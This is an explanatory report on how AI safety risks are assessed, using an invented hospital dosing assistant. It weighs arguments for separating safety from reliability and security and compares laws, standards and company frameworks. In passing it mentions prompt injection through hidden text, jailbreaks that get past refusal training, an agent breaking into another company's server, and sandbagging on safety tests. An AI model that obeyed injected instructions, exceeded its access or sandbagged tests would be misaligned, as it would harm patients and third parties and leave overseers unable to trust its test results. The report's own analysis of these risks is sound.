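# How the Safety Risks of AI Systems Are Evaluated, and Why Safety Needs Its Own Assessment

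## What a safety risk assessment is

A safety risk assessment is a structured study of how a system could harm people, property or the environment. Assessors list the ways harm could occur, estimate how bad and how likely each is, and judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, chemical plants, cars and military equipment. More recently, researchers have adapted the practice to AI systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data.

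ISO and IEC, the international bodies that publish standards for products and electrical equipment, define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A product can be safe in this sense even though every product carries some risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, so it recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

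### The terms

The following example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate the vocabulary. A hospital's AI assistant reads a patient's record and drafts medication orders, and a doctor approves or rejects each draft. The assistant takes its doses from the hospital's dosing table, which accounts for age, weight and diagnosis but not kidney function. Patients with poor kidney function clear many drugs slowly, so the usual dose can be too strong for them.

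| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to property or the environment | An overdose injures a patient |
| Hazard | A condition of a system that can lead to harm | The dosing table leaves out kidney function |
| Severity | How bad the harm is | Anything from nausea to death |
| Likelihood | How probable the harm is, or how often it happens in a stated period | 1 harmful order in 10,000 |
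| Risk | Severity combined with likelihood | 5 overdoses a year, some of them grave |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards | 0.5 overdoses a year |
| Fault | A defect in the system that stems from an error | A line of code that reads micrograms as milligrams |
| Failure | The system stops performing a required function, or performs it outside specified limits | A draft for a thousand times the intended dose |
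| Threat | A possible event, usually an adversary's doing, that would compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | An intruder rewrites the dosing table |

This report follows ISO/IEC for the meanings of harm, risk and residual risk, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, for those of hazard, threat, fault and failure. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a US Department of Transportation white paper written with NASA, uses "fault" differently, for a hazardous event in which part of a system operates in an undesired way. It also notes that some fields call hazards themselves faults, defects or errors. The difference matters for the hospital because its main hazard involves no fault in the code.

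Khlaaf also distinguishes risk assessment from risk management, which people often confuse. An assessment identifies, evaluates and reports the risks of a particular system. Risk management is an organization's continuing process for handling all its risks, and it includes assessments. For example, NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes this assurance as essentially a risk management activity, within which two standards require manufacturers of health IT and the organizations that use it to carry out particular assessments. The standard for user organizations, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), covers a system from deployment through maintenance to decommissioning, so risk management continues after any one assessment is finished.

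### The steps in order

ISO/IEC tell assessors to start a safety risk assessment by identifying the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and anyone else the product affects. Assessors then identify the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a tired doctor might approve twenty drafts in a row without reading them.

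Khlaaf adds a concept from driverless cars called the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions and uses a system is designed for. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm. Without a stated domain, Khlaaf argues, nobody can finish assessing a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications and each brings its own risks. She wants a separate assessment for each intended use, as in aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Her domain description covers the application, the people involved (from end users to the workers who label training data), the route by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organization's assets. For the invented hospital, the description might specify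 adult in-patients, 200 common drugs, one record system, and a doctor's approval for every order. The assessment would then not cover using the assistant in a children's ward, which is outside that domain.

Assessors next search for hazards. Khlaaf has them work through all the headings of the domain and their interactions, and log each hazard with its source, trigger and possible effects. One of her sample entries is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data represent some groups poorly; the trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. In another, a failed calculation passes a "not a number" value into a driverless car's speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control. More formal methods include failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from components, fault tree analysis (FTA), which starts from an unwanted event, and system-theoretic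 process analysis (STPA), which starts from unsafe commands and feedback.

Assessors then rate each hazard for severity and likelihood. ISO/IEC break the likelihood of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the hospital's 50,000 orders a year, the invented figures run like this:

- 1 order in 20 is for a patient with poor kidneys: 2,500 orders.
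- The assistant drafts too strong a dose in 1 of every 25 of those: 100 drafts.
- The doctor misses 1 in 10 of the bad drafts: 10 approved orders.
- Half of those injure the patient: 5 harmful orders.

The probability of a harmful order is 1/20 × 1/25 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 10,000, so 50,000 orders a year give the expected 5 harmful ones. Yu and colleagues write risk as probability times severity, R = P × S. If a harmful order keeps a patient in hospital four extra days on average, the risk is 0.0004 extra days per order, or 20 days a year.

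Numbers this neat are rare, so many assessors place each hazard on a grid instead. Khlaaf takes her grid from MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard. The numerical bands below are examples from an older edition, reproduced in slides from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA).

| Likelihood | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
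| Frequent | more than 1 in 10 | 1A | 2A | 3A | 4A |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1B | 2B | 3B | 4B |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1C | 2C | 3C | 4C |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1D | 2D | 3D | 4D |
| Improbable | less than 1 in 1,000,000 | 1E | 2E | 3E | 4E |

Cell 1A is the highest risk and 4E the lowest. The grid helps a team decide which hazards to deal with first, but its labels mean little without their definitions. In Khlaaf's worked example, "occasional" means a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Her severity scale rates death as "catastrophic", whereas the NHS, the British public health service, rates a single death as "major" and keeps "catastrophic" for harm to several patients. Some scales have no numbers, such as the likelihood scale in the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which runs from a "negligible or nearly negligible possibility" to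 "certain or almost certain".

A likelihood also needs a unit, such as per order or per year. The hospital's hazard is remote per order, which puts it in cell 1D if the overdose can kill. But if 5 harmful orders are expected per year and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99%, which would put the same hazard in 1A.

The assessors then compare the ratings with an acceptance criterion. ISO/IEC call this step risk evaluation and treat it as the second half of an assessment, after the analysis, in which assessors find hazards and estimate risks. Course notes from Central Connecticut State University (CCSU), based on Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, sort risks into three classes. An intolerable risk must never arise or must never end in an accident. A risk that is "as low as reasonably practical" has been reduced as far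 as cost and schedule allow. An acceptable risk justifies no further spending. Suppose the hospital's managers find 5 injured patients a year intolerable.

They then need safeguards, which ISO/IEC rank in three levels. Inherently safe design comes first, because protection built into a product tends to last, while guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Guards come second and information for users third. The hospital could remove the riskiest drugs from the assistant's list (design), install a program that blocks any dose above the limit for the patient's kidney function (a guard), or put a warning on the doctor's screen (information). Khlaaf turns each chosen safeguard into a safety requirement, which is added to the ordinary requirements. For example, a driverless car is ordinarily required to get into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement derived from this forbids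 it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner beyond a set limit.

Last, the assessors rate the hazard again. If the hospital installs the blocking program, the program catches 90 of the 100 bad drafts, and the doctor misses one of the ten that get through, the expected number of harmful orders falls from 5 a year to 0.5. The rating on the grid doesn't change, because 1 in 100,000 is still "remote". Critics of such grids complain about this coarseness. The second rating also has to cover the whole chain. If doctors come to rely on the program and miss two bad drafts in ten instead of one, the expected number is 1 harmful order a year, twice the estimate. The program may also delay a strong dose that a patient urgently needs. ISO/IEC caution against measures that reduce one risk but create another intolerable one. Khlaaf has assessors repeat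 the cycle of safeguards and ratings until no undesirable risk is left.

### Whether 0.5 is acceptable

Half a harmful order a year means an average of one injured patient every two years, and roughly a 39% chance of at least one in any given year. After this calculation, somebody still has to decide whether the hospital may use the assistant.

That decision could reasonably change with the severity of the harm, since one death every two years on average is much worse than one case of nausea. ISO/IEC also allow assessors to compare a product with similar ones, so they could compare the assistant with doctors working without it. The assistant is a large improvement if those doctors would injure 8 patients a year on the same orders, but it makes care less safe if they would injure only one every ten years. The number of hospitals matters too, because ten hospitals of the same size using the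 same assistant would together expect 5 harmful orders a year, the figure that the managers rejected for one hospital.

According to ISO/IEC, tolerable risk depends on the current values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and suitability and cost. They also want the tolerable level reviewed when new technology makes a further reduction affordable. The CCSU notes say that human, social and political considerations determine what is acceptable, and that most societies grow less willing to accept risk over time. An assessor can set out those considerations and record who decided. The example is also simplified in that it has only one hazard, whereas real systems have many. Yu and colleagues want risk assessed both for each hazard, to set priorities, and for the system as a whole, because individually tolerable risks may add up to an intolerable one.

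### Where the figures come from

Each link in the chain needs its own kind of evidence. A hazard analysis should show whether the kidney problem has been identified. Tests before release measure how often the assistant drafts too strong a dose in the cases the testers chose. Only a trial with doctors can show how many bad drafts they miss. Analysts use risk models and expert judgement to estimate figures that nobody has measured and to combine them with the other evidence. Once the assistant is in use, incident investigations reconstruct how a particular patient was harmed, and operating records show whether the yearly total is near 0.5 or near 5. A safety case is a structured argument that uses all this evidence to support the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

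### Three questions about one system

The hospital could ask whether its assistant drafts orders as specified. This is a question about technical risk, which testers can answer by comparing the drafts with the dosing table. The CCSU notes call this property reliability, meaning conformance to a specification. The line of code that reads micrograms as milligrams would reduce reliability, and so would a draft that arrives a minute late, even if it hurts nobody.

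Security concerns whether someone can tamper with the assistant. An intruder might edit the dosing table, or a letter scanned into the patient's record might contain hidden text that the assistant treats as an instruction. According to Khlaaf, security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety protects the surroundings from the system.

The safety question is whether the assistant can hurt a patient, and showing that it is reliable and secure does not answer it. In the case of the kidney hazard, the assistant could match its specification in every draft, with no intruder involved, and still injure five patients a year because the specification is wrong. The CCSU notes list such specification errors among the reasons reliable systems can be unsafe. Yu and colleagues also treat safety, security and reliability as separate perspectives on risk, none of which can substitute for another.

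The three do overlap. A wrong unit can poison someone, and so can a table that has been tampered with. For this reason, Khlaaf allows a threat to count as a type of hazard. People still disagree about how much security work a safety assessment should include. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a consultation that closed in September 2026, asked manufacturers and users whether the two clinical safety standards should include specific cybersecurity requirements, according to the trade site HTN.

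## Arguments for assessing safety apart from reliability and security

The kidney hazard in the invented hospital would pass both a reliability test and a security test. A sceptic could answer that the hospital needs a better specification, not another kind of assessment. Khlaaf disagrees. Her 2023 paper, which contains no experiment, argues from four premises that neither reliability engineering nor cybersecurity can replace a safety assessment.

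### Khlaaf's four premises

The main premise is that a system can do harm by meeting its specification. Engineers of safety-critical equipment take this for granted, and they add safety functions such as automatic shutdown because a machine can become dangerous while running as intended. Khlaaf adds that the intent itself can be the problem. If a landlord ordered a tool to pick out the tenants least likely to contest an eviction, the tool would harm those tenants by working correctly.

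Khlaaf next argues that software fails differently from hardware. Pumps wear out and radiation can damage electronics, so hardware engineers measure how often parts fail and quote a mean time between failures. Software doesn't wear out. Her example of a software failure is a race condition, a bug in which two threads wrongly use the same variable at the same time. It exists from the day somebody writes it until somebody changes the design. She concludes that counting random failures is infeasible for software and would miss the design problems behind its real failures. Makers of aircraft and car software instead use stricter development methods when the software has to remove more risk. Khlaaf doubts that this is enough for trained models, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that code behaves as specified, also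 had no ready equivalent for such models when she wrote.

This premise needs a qualification, because a design fault can still cause harm at a measurable rate. The hospital's assistant ignores kidney function every time, but only 1 order in 20 is for a patient with poor kidneys, so overdoses occur irregularly and the hospital can count them. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that statistical models usually work well for accidental failures, given enough data and setting aside rare surprises. Khlaaf's point still holds in a narrower form, because the rate applies only to a particular mix of patients. If the hospital moves the assistant to a kidney ward, the old rate won't predict overdoses there, even though the code hasn't changed.

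Khlaaf's third premise is that vulnerability scores don't measure harm to others. Security teams rank weaknesses with schemes such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and DREAD. Some AI researchers had proposed similar scores for ranking the harms that outsiders report through bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws. Khlaaf objects that CVSS and DREAD, as they stood in March 2023, rated only the severity and likelihood of vulnerabilities, and did so subjectively. An assessor could use either scheme to score the chance that an intruder edits the hospital's dosing table. The missing kidney column would get no score, because it could harm a patient without anyone exploiting it.

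Khlaaf has a related complaint about the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organization notices and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which she would call boundary or stress testing. This is useful safety work, but a customer who reads that a company has "red-teamed" its model may wrongly conclude that the company has tested its defences.

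The last premise is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and values, is different from safety. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement, because developers are trying to build a system that behaves the way somebody wants. A system that meets this requirement may still hurt people. Many AI researchers treat alignment as the core of safety, and she thinks this confusion has let developers neglect safety by pointing to a system that works as they intended.

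One objection is that a system that fully shared human values would be safe, because people don't want to be harmed. Khlaaf answers that even a specification written to prevent harm leaves hazards that nobody thought of, as in other safety-critical systems. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, list alignment among the qualities that make a system safe to use. Their definition is broad enough to rule out a robot that disables its own vision to achieve a room free of mess. Part of the disagreement is over whose intent counts. If alignment means doing what the developer or the customer wants, the landlord's tool is aligned but harmful, and Khlaaf is right. If it means respecting the interests of everyone affected, somebody first has to find out who those people are and what could happen to them, which is much of a safety assessment.

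### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Khlaaf draws on older work by Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson uses "reliability" much as the CCSU notes do, but defines it as a probability over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. ISO/IEC defines it as freedom from intolerable risk, so a dangerous plant that has not yet had an accident meets Leveson's definition but not ISO/IEC's.

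Her simplest example is a chemical plant that is reliable but unsafe because it makes its product without fail while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. The plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how its owners may carry out that mission. Conversely, an operator who averts an accident by departing from the written procedure has behaved unreliably but safely. Making a system more reliable can even make it less safe. Engineers can strengthen a pressure tank so that it fails less often, but it may then burst at a higher pressure and do more damage.

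Leveson's larger example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, killing 193 people. The ship was not on its usual route, and the ramp at Zeebrugge couldn't reach its upper car deck, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The man who should have closed the bow doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who normally stayed to check, had left early to keep to the schedule. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. Water flooded the car deck, which the designers had left without dividers so that vehicles could drive on and off easily. Yet a sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived without incident.

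According to Leveson, the people who designed the ship and the harbour, managed the cargo and set the timetable each made reasonable decisions given what they knew, but none saw how those decisions would combine. The chemical plant is a clearer example than the ferry, where one person plainly failed to do his job. Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She therefore considers FMEA unsuitable for safety analysis because it starts from component failures, and fault trees inadequate where they concentrate on such failures.

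In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, Leveson explained why engineers could long treat reliability and safety as the same thing. They could test simple electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove design errors before use, so only component failures were left to cause accidents. Nobody can test a system with a lot of software that thoroughly. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) extend the distinction between reliability and safety to employees. Air traffic controllers work for an organization whose main purpose is safety, so doing their jobs reliably helps prevent accidents. Most organizations have a different main purpose, and employees can pursue it very reliably while making accidents more likely.

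Reliability testing can cover any hazard that somebody has already found. If the hospital wrote "adjust every dose for kidney function" into the specification, testers could check that requirement like any other, and the reliability test would also be a safety test. But Khlaaf's safety requirements come out of the risk assessment, so the specification cannot be complete until the assessors have done their work. The search for hazards therefore needs separate attention. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the search has to extend well beyond the model, to the setting, the people affected and the institutions around it. In the hospital, for example, retraining the model would not add the missing column to the table.

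A single counterexample, such as a polluting plant that never misses a production target, is enough to refute the claim that reliable systems are safe and to show that a reliability test leaves out a whole category of harm. It doesn't show how many plants pollute, or how many patients hospitals would injure by skipping the safety assessment. The argument holds whether the kidney hazard hurts five patients a year or one in a century. It also doesn't show that assessors who look for such hazards will find them.

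### Direction of harm or intent

Assessing safety separately requires knowing where it stops and security begins. Khlaaf distinguishes them by the direction of the harm, with safety protecting the surroundings and security protecting the system. Zhao (2026) reports in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same* in its English version) that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how to justify confidence in critical systems, describe classical usage in the same way. Zhao cautions that this is a concise view and not a complete definition.

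Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

Lin and colleagues sort harms by intent, even though the patient is equally injured either way, because accidents and attacks call for different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum for her version. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication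 code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that Eve doesn't have.

Qi and colleagues describe the same contrast as two optimization problems. Let θ stand for the designers' choices, x for a situation the system meets, and L(θ, x) for the resulting loss. Designers guarding against accidents choose θ to minimize the average loss, E[L(θ, x)], over the situations that normally arise. Designers guarding against an adversary who picks the situation have to minimize the worst loss, maxₓ L(θ, x), which can be much larger than the average. Suppose a certain phrase in a patient's record makes the hospital's assistant multiply the dose by ten, and the phrase occurs by chance in one order in a million. At 50,000 orders a year, the hospital should expect it once in 20 years. An attacker who learns the phrase can put it into every record they can edit.

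For many cases, the choice of boundary makes no difference. Four cases show where it does.

| Case | By direction of harm | By intent | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a model's help in hurting other people | Safety, because the system contributes to harm outside itself | Security, because the user means harm | No |
| An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads it deletes a stranger's files | Security when the attacker takes control of the agent, safety when the agent deletes the files | Security, because an attacker is behind it | In part |
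| An agent damages a third party's property without anyone having told it to | Safety | Safety, because there is no adversary | Yes |
| A tool gives an accurate answer, its user misreads it, and someone gets hurt | Safety, provided that the "system" includes the screen and the user | Safety, because nobody meant harm | Yes |

Misuse causes the sharpest disagreement, and it is a problem for the intent boundary between safety and security. Lin and colleagues place deliberate misuse under security, but their formal definition of security covers attacks on the AI system itself. A user who types a question and gets a dangerous answer has attacked the system only if he first had to trick it past its filters. In an organization where the safety team looks for accidents and the security team looks for intrusions, plain misuse could be neither team's responsibility.

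The injected instruction is also hard to classify by intent. Lin and colleagues describe a hijacked car that crashes as a security breach leading to a "safety failure". But their definition of safety covers only unintended harm, so the crash shouldn't count as a safety failure if the hijacker wanted it. They seem to be classifying it by the direction of harm instead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) avoids this problem by defining safety as the prevention of unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial". Under that definition, an injected instruction is a security failure that causes a safety harm.

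The two boundaries agree about the agent that does damage unprompted, but only once it is clear which system is being assessed. If an agent breaks into another company's server to fetch a file it needs, the agent's developer has a safety failure and the server's owner has a security breach. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, requires a clear definition of the system before deciding what is relevant to safety. It also treats safety as a matter of harm to the environment and security as protection from intentional misuse, which mixes the two boundaries. As a result, misuse that injures people belongs to both categories, while a power surge that wipes a model and hurts nobody belongs to neither.

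The misread tool matters most for the argument about separate assessment because it would pass both accuracy tests and attack tests. It is also easy to overlook. Lin and colleagues' nearest example is a user who relies on wrong medical advice, and Qi and colleagues mention lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. In both examples the model was at fault. An accurate tool can cause the same harm if its screen is badly laid out, which is one reason Khlaaf includes end users and interfaces in her description of a system's domain.

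Another drawback of intent is that investigators often can't establish it. Qi and colleagues point to people who give a chatbot provocative input out of curiosity or for fun, as in the failure of Microsoft's Tay. It is usually easier to find out who was hurt. But knowing the direction of the harm doesn't tell a defender whether to use a checksum or a secret key. Qi and colleagues address this by treating direction and intent as separate questions. An assessor who asks both can describe ordinary misuse, in which an adversary endangers people outside the system, without forcing it into either category.

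### The case for a joint process

Qi and colleagues want safety and security assessments to stay connected, and argue that risk management must explicitly cover both, whatever definitions people prefer. Their main reason is that many safeguards against accidents fail against attackers. Developers reduce accidental harm by training models to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters, but attackers get around these measures with jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get past a model's restrictions. A safety assessor who considered only ordinary users would approve a safeguard that a determined attacker could defeat.

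Safety and security teams that don't communicate could also undermine each other's work. Lin and colleagues note that training a model to withstand attacks may make it less accurate for honest users, and that the transparency that engineers want for debugging may reveal its weak points. Zhao gives examples from machinery, where remote diagnostic links and emergency maintenance passwords, installed for safety, give attackers new ways in.

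Qi and colleagues also offer some evidence that security is overlooked when it isn't named explicitly. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on the matter in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on a language model by Touvron and colleagues, and found 299 matches for "safety" and 5 for "security". The word count is weak evidence, because writers can discuss attacks under other names. The medical device example is stronger, but it shows a safety process that left out security, which is the reverse of Khlaaf's worry. The remedy for both problems is to state each objective separately, whether or not the same people then pursue both.

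A dispute over jailbreaks shows why evaluators need to state their objectives. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-making instructions a tricked model gives are too naive to be useful in practice, so nobody is in more danger. Qi and colleagues reply that the jailbreak still breaks a property the system was supposed to have, and that defenders should learn to protect that property before models become more dangerous. The critics are making a claim about safety, and Qi and colleagues are making one about security. Both claims can be true of the same test, which a single pass-or-fail result would hide.

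A different worry about separation dates from 2021, when Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two colleagues urged NIST, the US standards agency, to presume that AI risks extend those of earlier technology unless someone proves otherwise. According to Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Grotto feared a "separate silo" for AI because AI systems would work alongside and inside older ones. He objected to a special framework for AI, not to a separate assessment of safety, and Khlaaf avoids such a silo by borrowing a military risk grid. His point about embedding still applies to safety assessment, because a team that examined only the AI model would miss what happens when the model interacts with the hospital's other software.

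### Joint analysis without merged concepts

Security-informed safety is one way engineers combine safety and security. Its slogan is "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Zhao interprets this to mean that a security problem can defeat an argument that a system is safe, but is still distinct from a safety problem. Khlaaf similarly proposes running security threat modelling within a larger safety assessment, so that analysts can trace a threat to the people it might injure.

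Zhao's example is a driverless car whose makers claim to have safeguards for every hazardous situation they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. The makers' claim is now false, even if their hazard analysis was thorough. To catch this, reviewers must ask for a threat model and for evidence that the update check works. Zhao fears that they won't ask if their language has only one word for safety and security. Chinese engineers use *anquan* for both, so a review panel that hears of an "anquan problem" may only recheck the hazard analysis. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word with overtones of guarding and protection, for security.

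English has separate words for safety and security, but speakers still confuse them, and the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025 may have encouraged this. Zhao did not measure whether review panels that use one word for both overlook more threats, so the size of the effect is unknown. Qi and colleagues observe that Russian also has a single word, *bezopasnost*, and that the distinction mattered in nuclear diplomacy. The United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because details of how it guarded its weapons could expose their vulnerabilities. Negotiators therefore had to specify which they meant.

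Zhao points to a framework by Johnson and Kelly that keeps safety and security work relatively independent, because the two professions differ in their methods, vocabulary and outlook, but has the teams exchange information at set points. In the hospital, the safety team would tell the security team that a change to the dosing table could kill, and the security team would explain how easily an intruder could make that change. This meets much of what Qi and colleagues ask for, since they want both objectives covered but don't insist that one team cover them. The cost of running two processes could still be heavy for a small developer.

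Whether to separate safety from security is also a question for incident reporting. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has developed a common framework for reporting AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an opinion post on the OECD's AI site, argues for adding special fields for security incidents or handling them in a parallel process. In one of its examples, a face-recognition system consistently fails to recognize people with certain features as human, and those reporting the incident need to record the harm and who was harmed. If burglars learn to alter their features so that a home security camera misses them, investigators need further facts, such as how easy the trick is, how many people know it, and which other products share the camera's components.

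Publishing those facts can be dangerous. Security professionals warn everyone about a weakness that attackers already know, but they tend to keep a little-known one quiet until the makers have fixed it. Most other incidents involve no such secret. For example, no attacker was involved when a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate and officials fined an unrelated person. A form that required attack details for every such case would make the important facts harder to find. Since investigators may not know at first whether an incident reveals an exploitable weakness, the post also calls for a clear way to move incidents from the safety process to the security process.

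The post treats security as a branch of safety because it counts every security incident as a harm event. But in the jailbreak that produced useless bomb instructions, an attacker broke a safeguard, which Qi and colleagues count as a security failure, and nobody was harmed. A reporting system limited to harm events would leave that jailbreak out.

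## What laws, standards and companies require, and what practitioners do

### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act covers safety and technical quality in separate articles. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the invented hospital's assistant counted as high-risk, its maker could not satisfy Article 9 just by showing that every draft matches the dosing table and that no intruder can edit the table. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework makes a similar division, listing "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system.

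Standards differ on whose losses count as a risk. The ISO/IEC safety guide defines risk in terms of harm to people, property and the environment. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, its counterpart for AI, define it in terms of an organization's objectives. A hospital that follows the objectives-based definition may list an overdose alongside a late delivery or a lost contract. Its managers can still put patients first if the objectives they chose do so, but the ISO/IEC guide counts an injury to a patient as harm regardless of the hospital's objectives.

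The AI Act places further binding obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way to meet them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers of such models to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is both its published framework under the California law and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the European code. When OpenAI released it on May 28, 2026, the company said that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table below includes the July version.

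| Document | Status | Harm to people as a separate item | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Law | Yes, with risks to fundamental rights | Risk management for each high-risk system |
| ISO/IEC safety guide | Guidance for people who draft standards | Yes, with harm to property and the environment | Identify users and uses, find hazards, estimate and evaluate risks, reduce them |
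| NHS England's two clinical standards | Required of health IT makers and user organizations | Yes, harm to patients | Clinical risk assessments, repeated over the system's life |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary standards | Only through the organization's objectives | Risk management measured against those objectives |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company policy | Only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Test capabilities against thresholds, then review safeguards |
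| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Written to meet legal requirements | Only severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident | Place models in risk tiers, then judge the residual risk |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | Only catastrophic harm | Compare capabilities with thresholds, then argue that the risk is low |

All three company frameworks cover harm to people only when it is very large. The kidney hazard belongs in an assessment under Article 9 or the NHS standards, but none of the company frameworks would cover it, even if one of those companies had built the model inside the hospital's assistant.

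### What the companies track

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. A capability gets onto the list if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** somebody can describe how the capability would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the capability closely track the potential for harm.
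- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

The kidney hazard is plausible and measurable, and a fatal overdose is irremediable. Five injuries a year at one hospital is far below the severity threshold, but 1,000 hospitals using the same assistant would expect 5,000 a year, which might reach the threshold if most were grave. The hazard would probably still fail the novelty criterion, because doctors gave kidney patients excessive doses long before 2021. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers less severe harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the gravest risks get attention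 in proportion to their size.

OpenAI also lists research categories, which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. They include helping with nuclear or radiological weapons, surviving and replicating without human help, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use.

Persuasion was one of four tracked risks in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework of December 2023. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it to other parts of the company's work, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI brought it back in May 2026, as "harmful manipulation", in its Frontier Governance Framework.

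Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* uses this episode to explain how companies choose which risks to cover. Maynard rewrote the preprint from a draft he had made with an AI model. He compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and finds that most of the companies' voluntary frameworks omit harmful manipulation, though the companies describe it fluently where the law requires them to. He infers that a risk tends to stay in a company's own framework if it is severe, easy to measure and audit, and can be managed without putting the company at too great a competitive disadvantage. The dates support his claim that regulators influenced which risks were covered, but they can't show what OpenAI's managers were thinking in 2025, when their published criteria gave a reason for leaving persuasion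 out.

Companies may also assess a risk only lightly even when the law requires them to cover it. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. But it has no risk tiers for manipulation yet and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. It argues that monitoring a model after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand, since much of the harm would come from organized campaigns.

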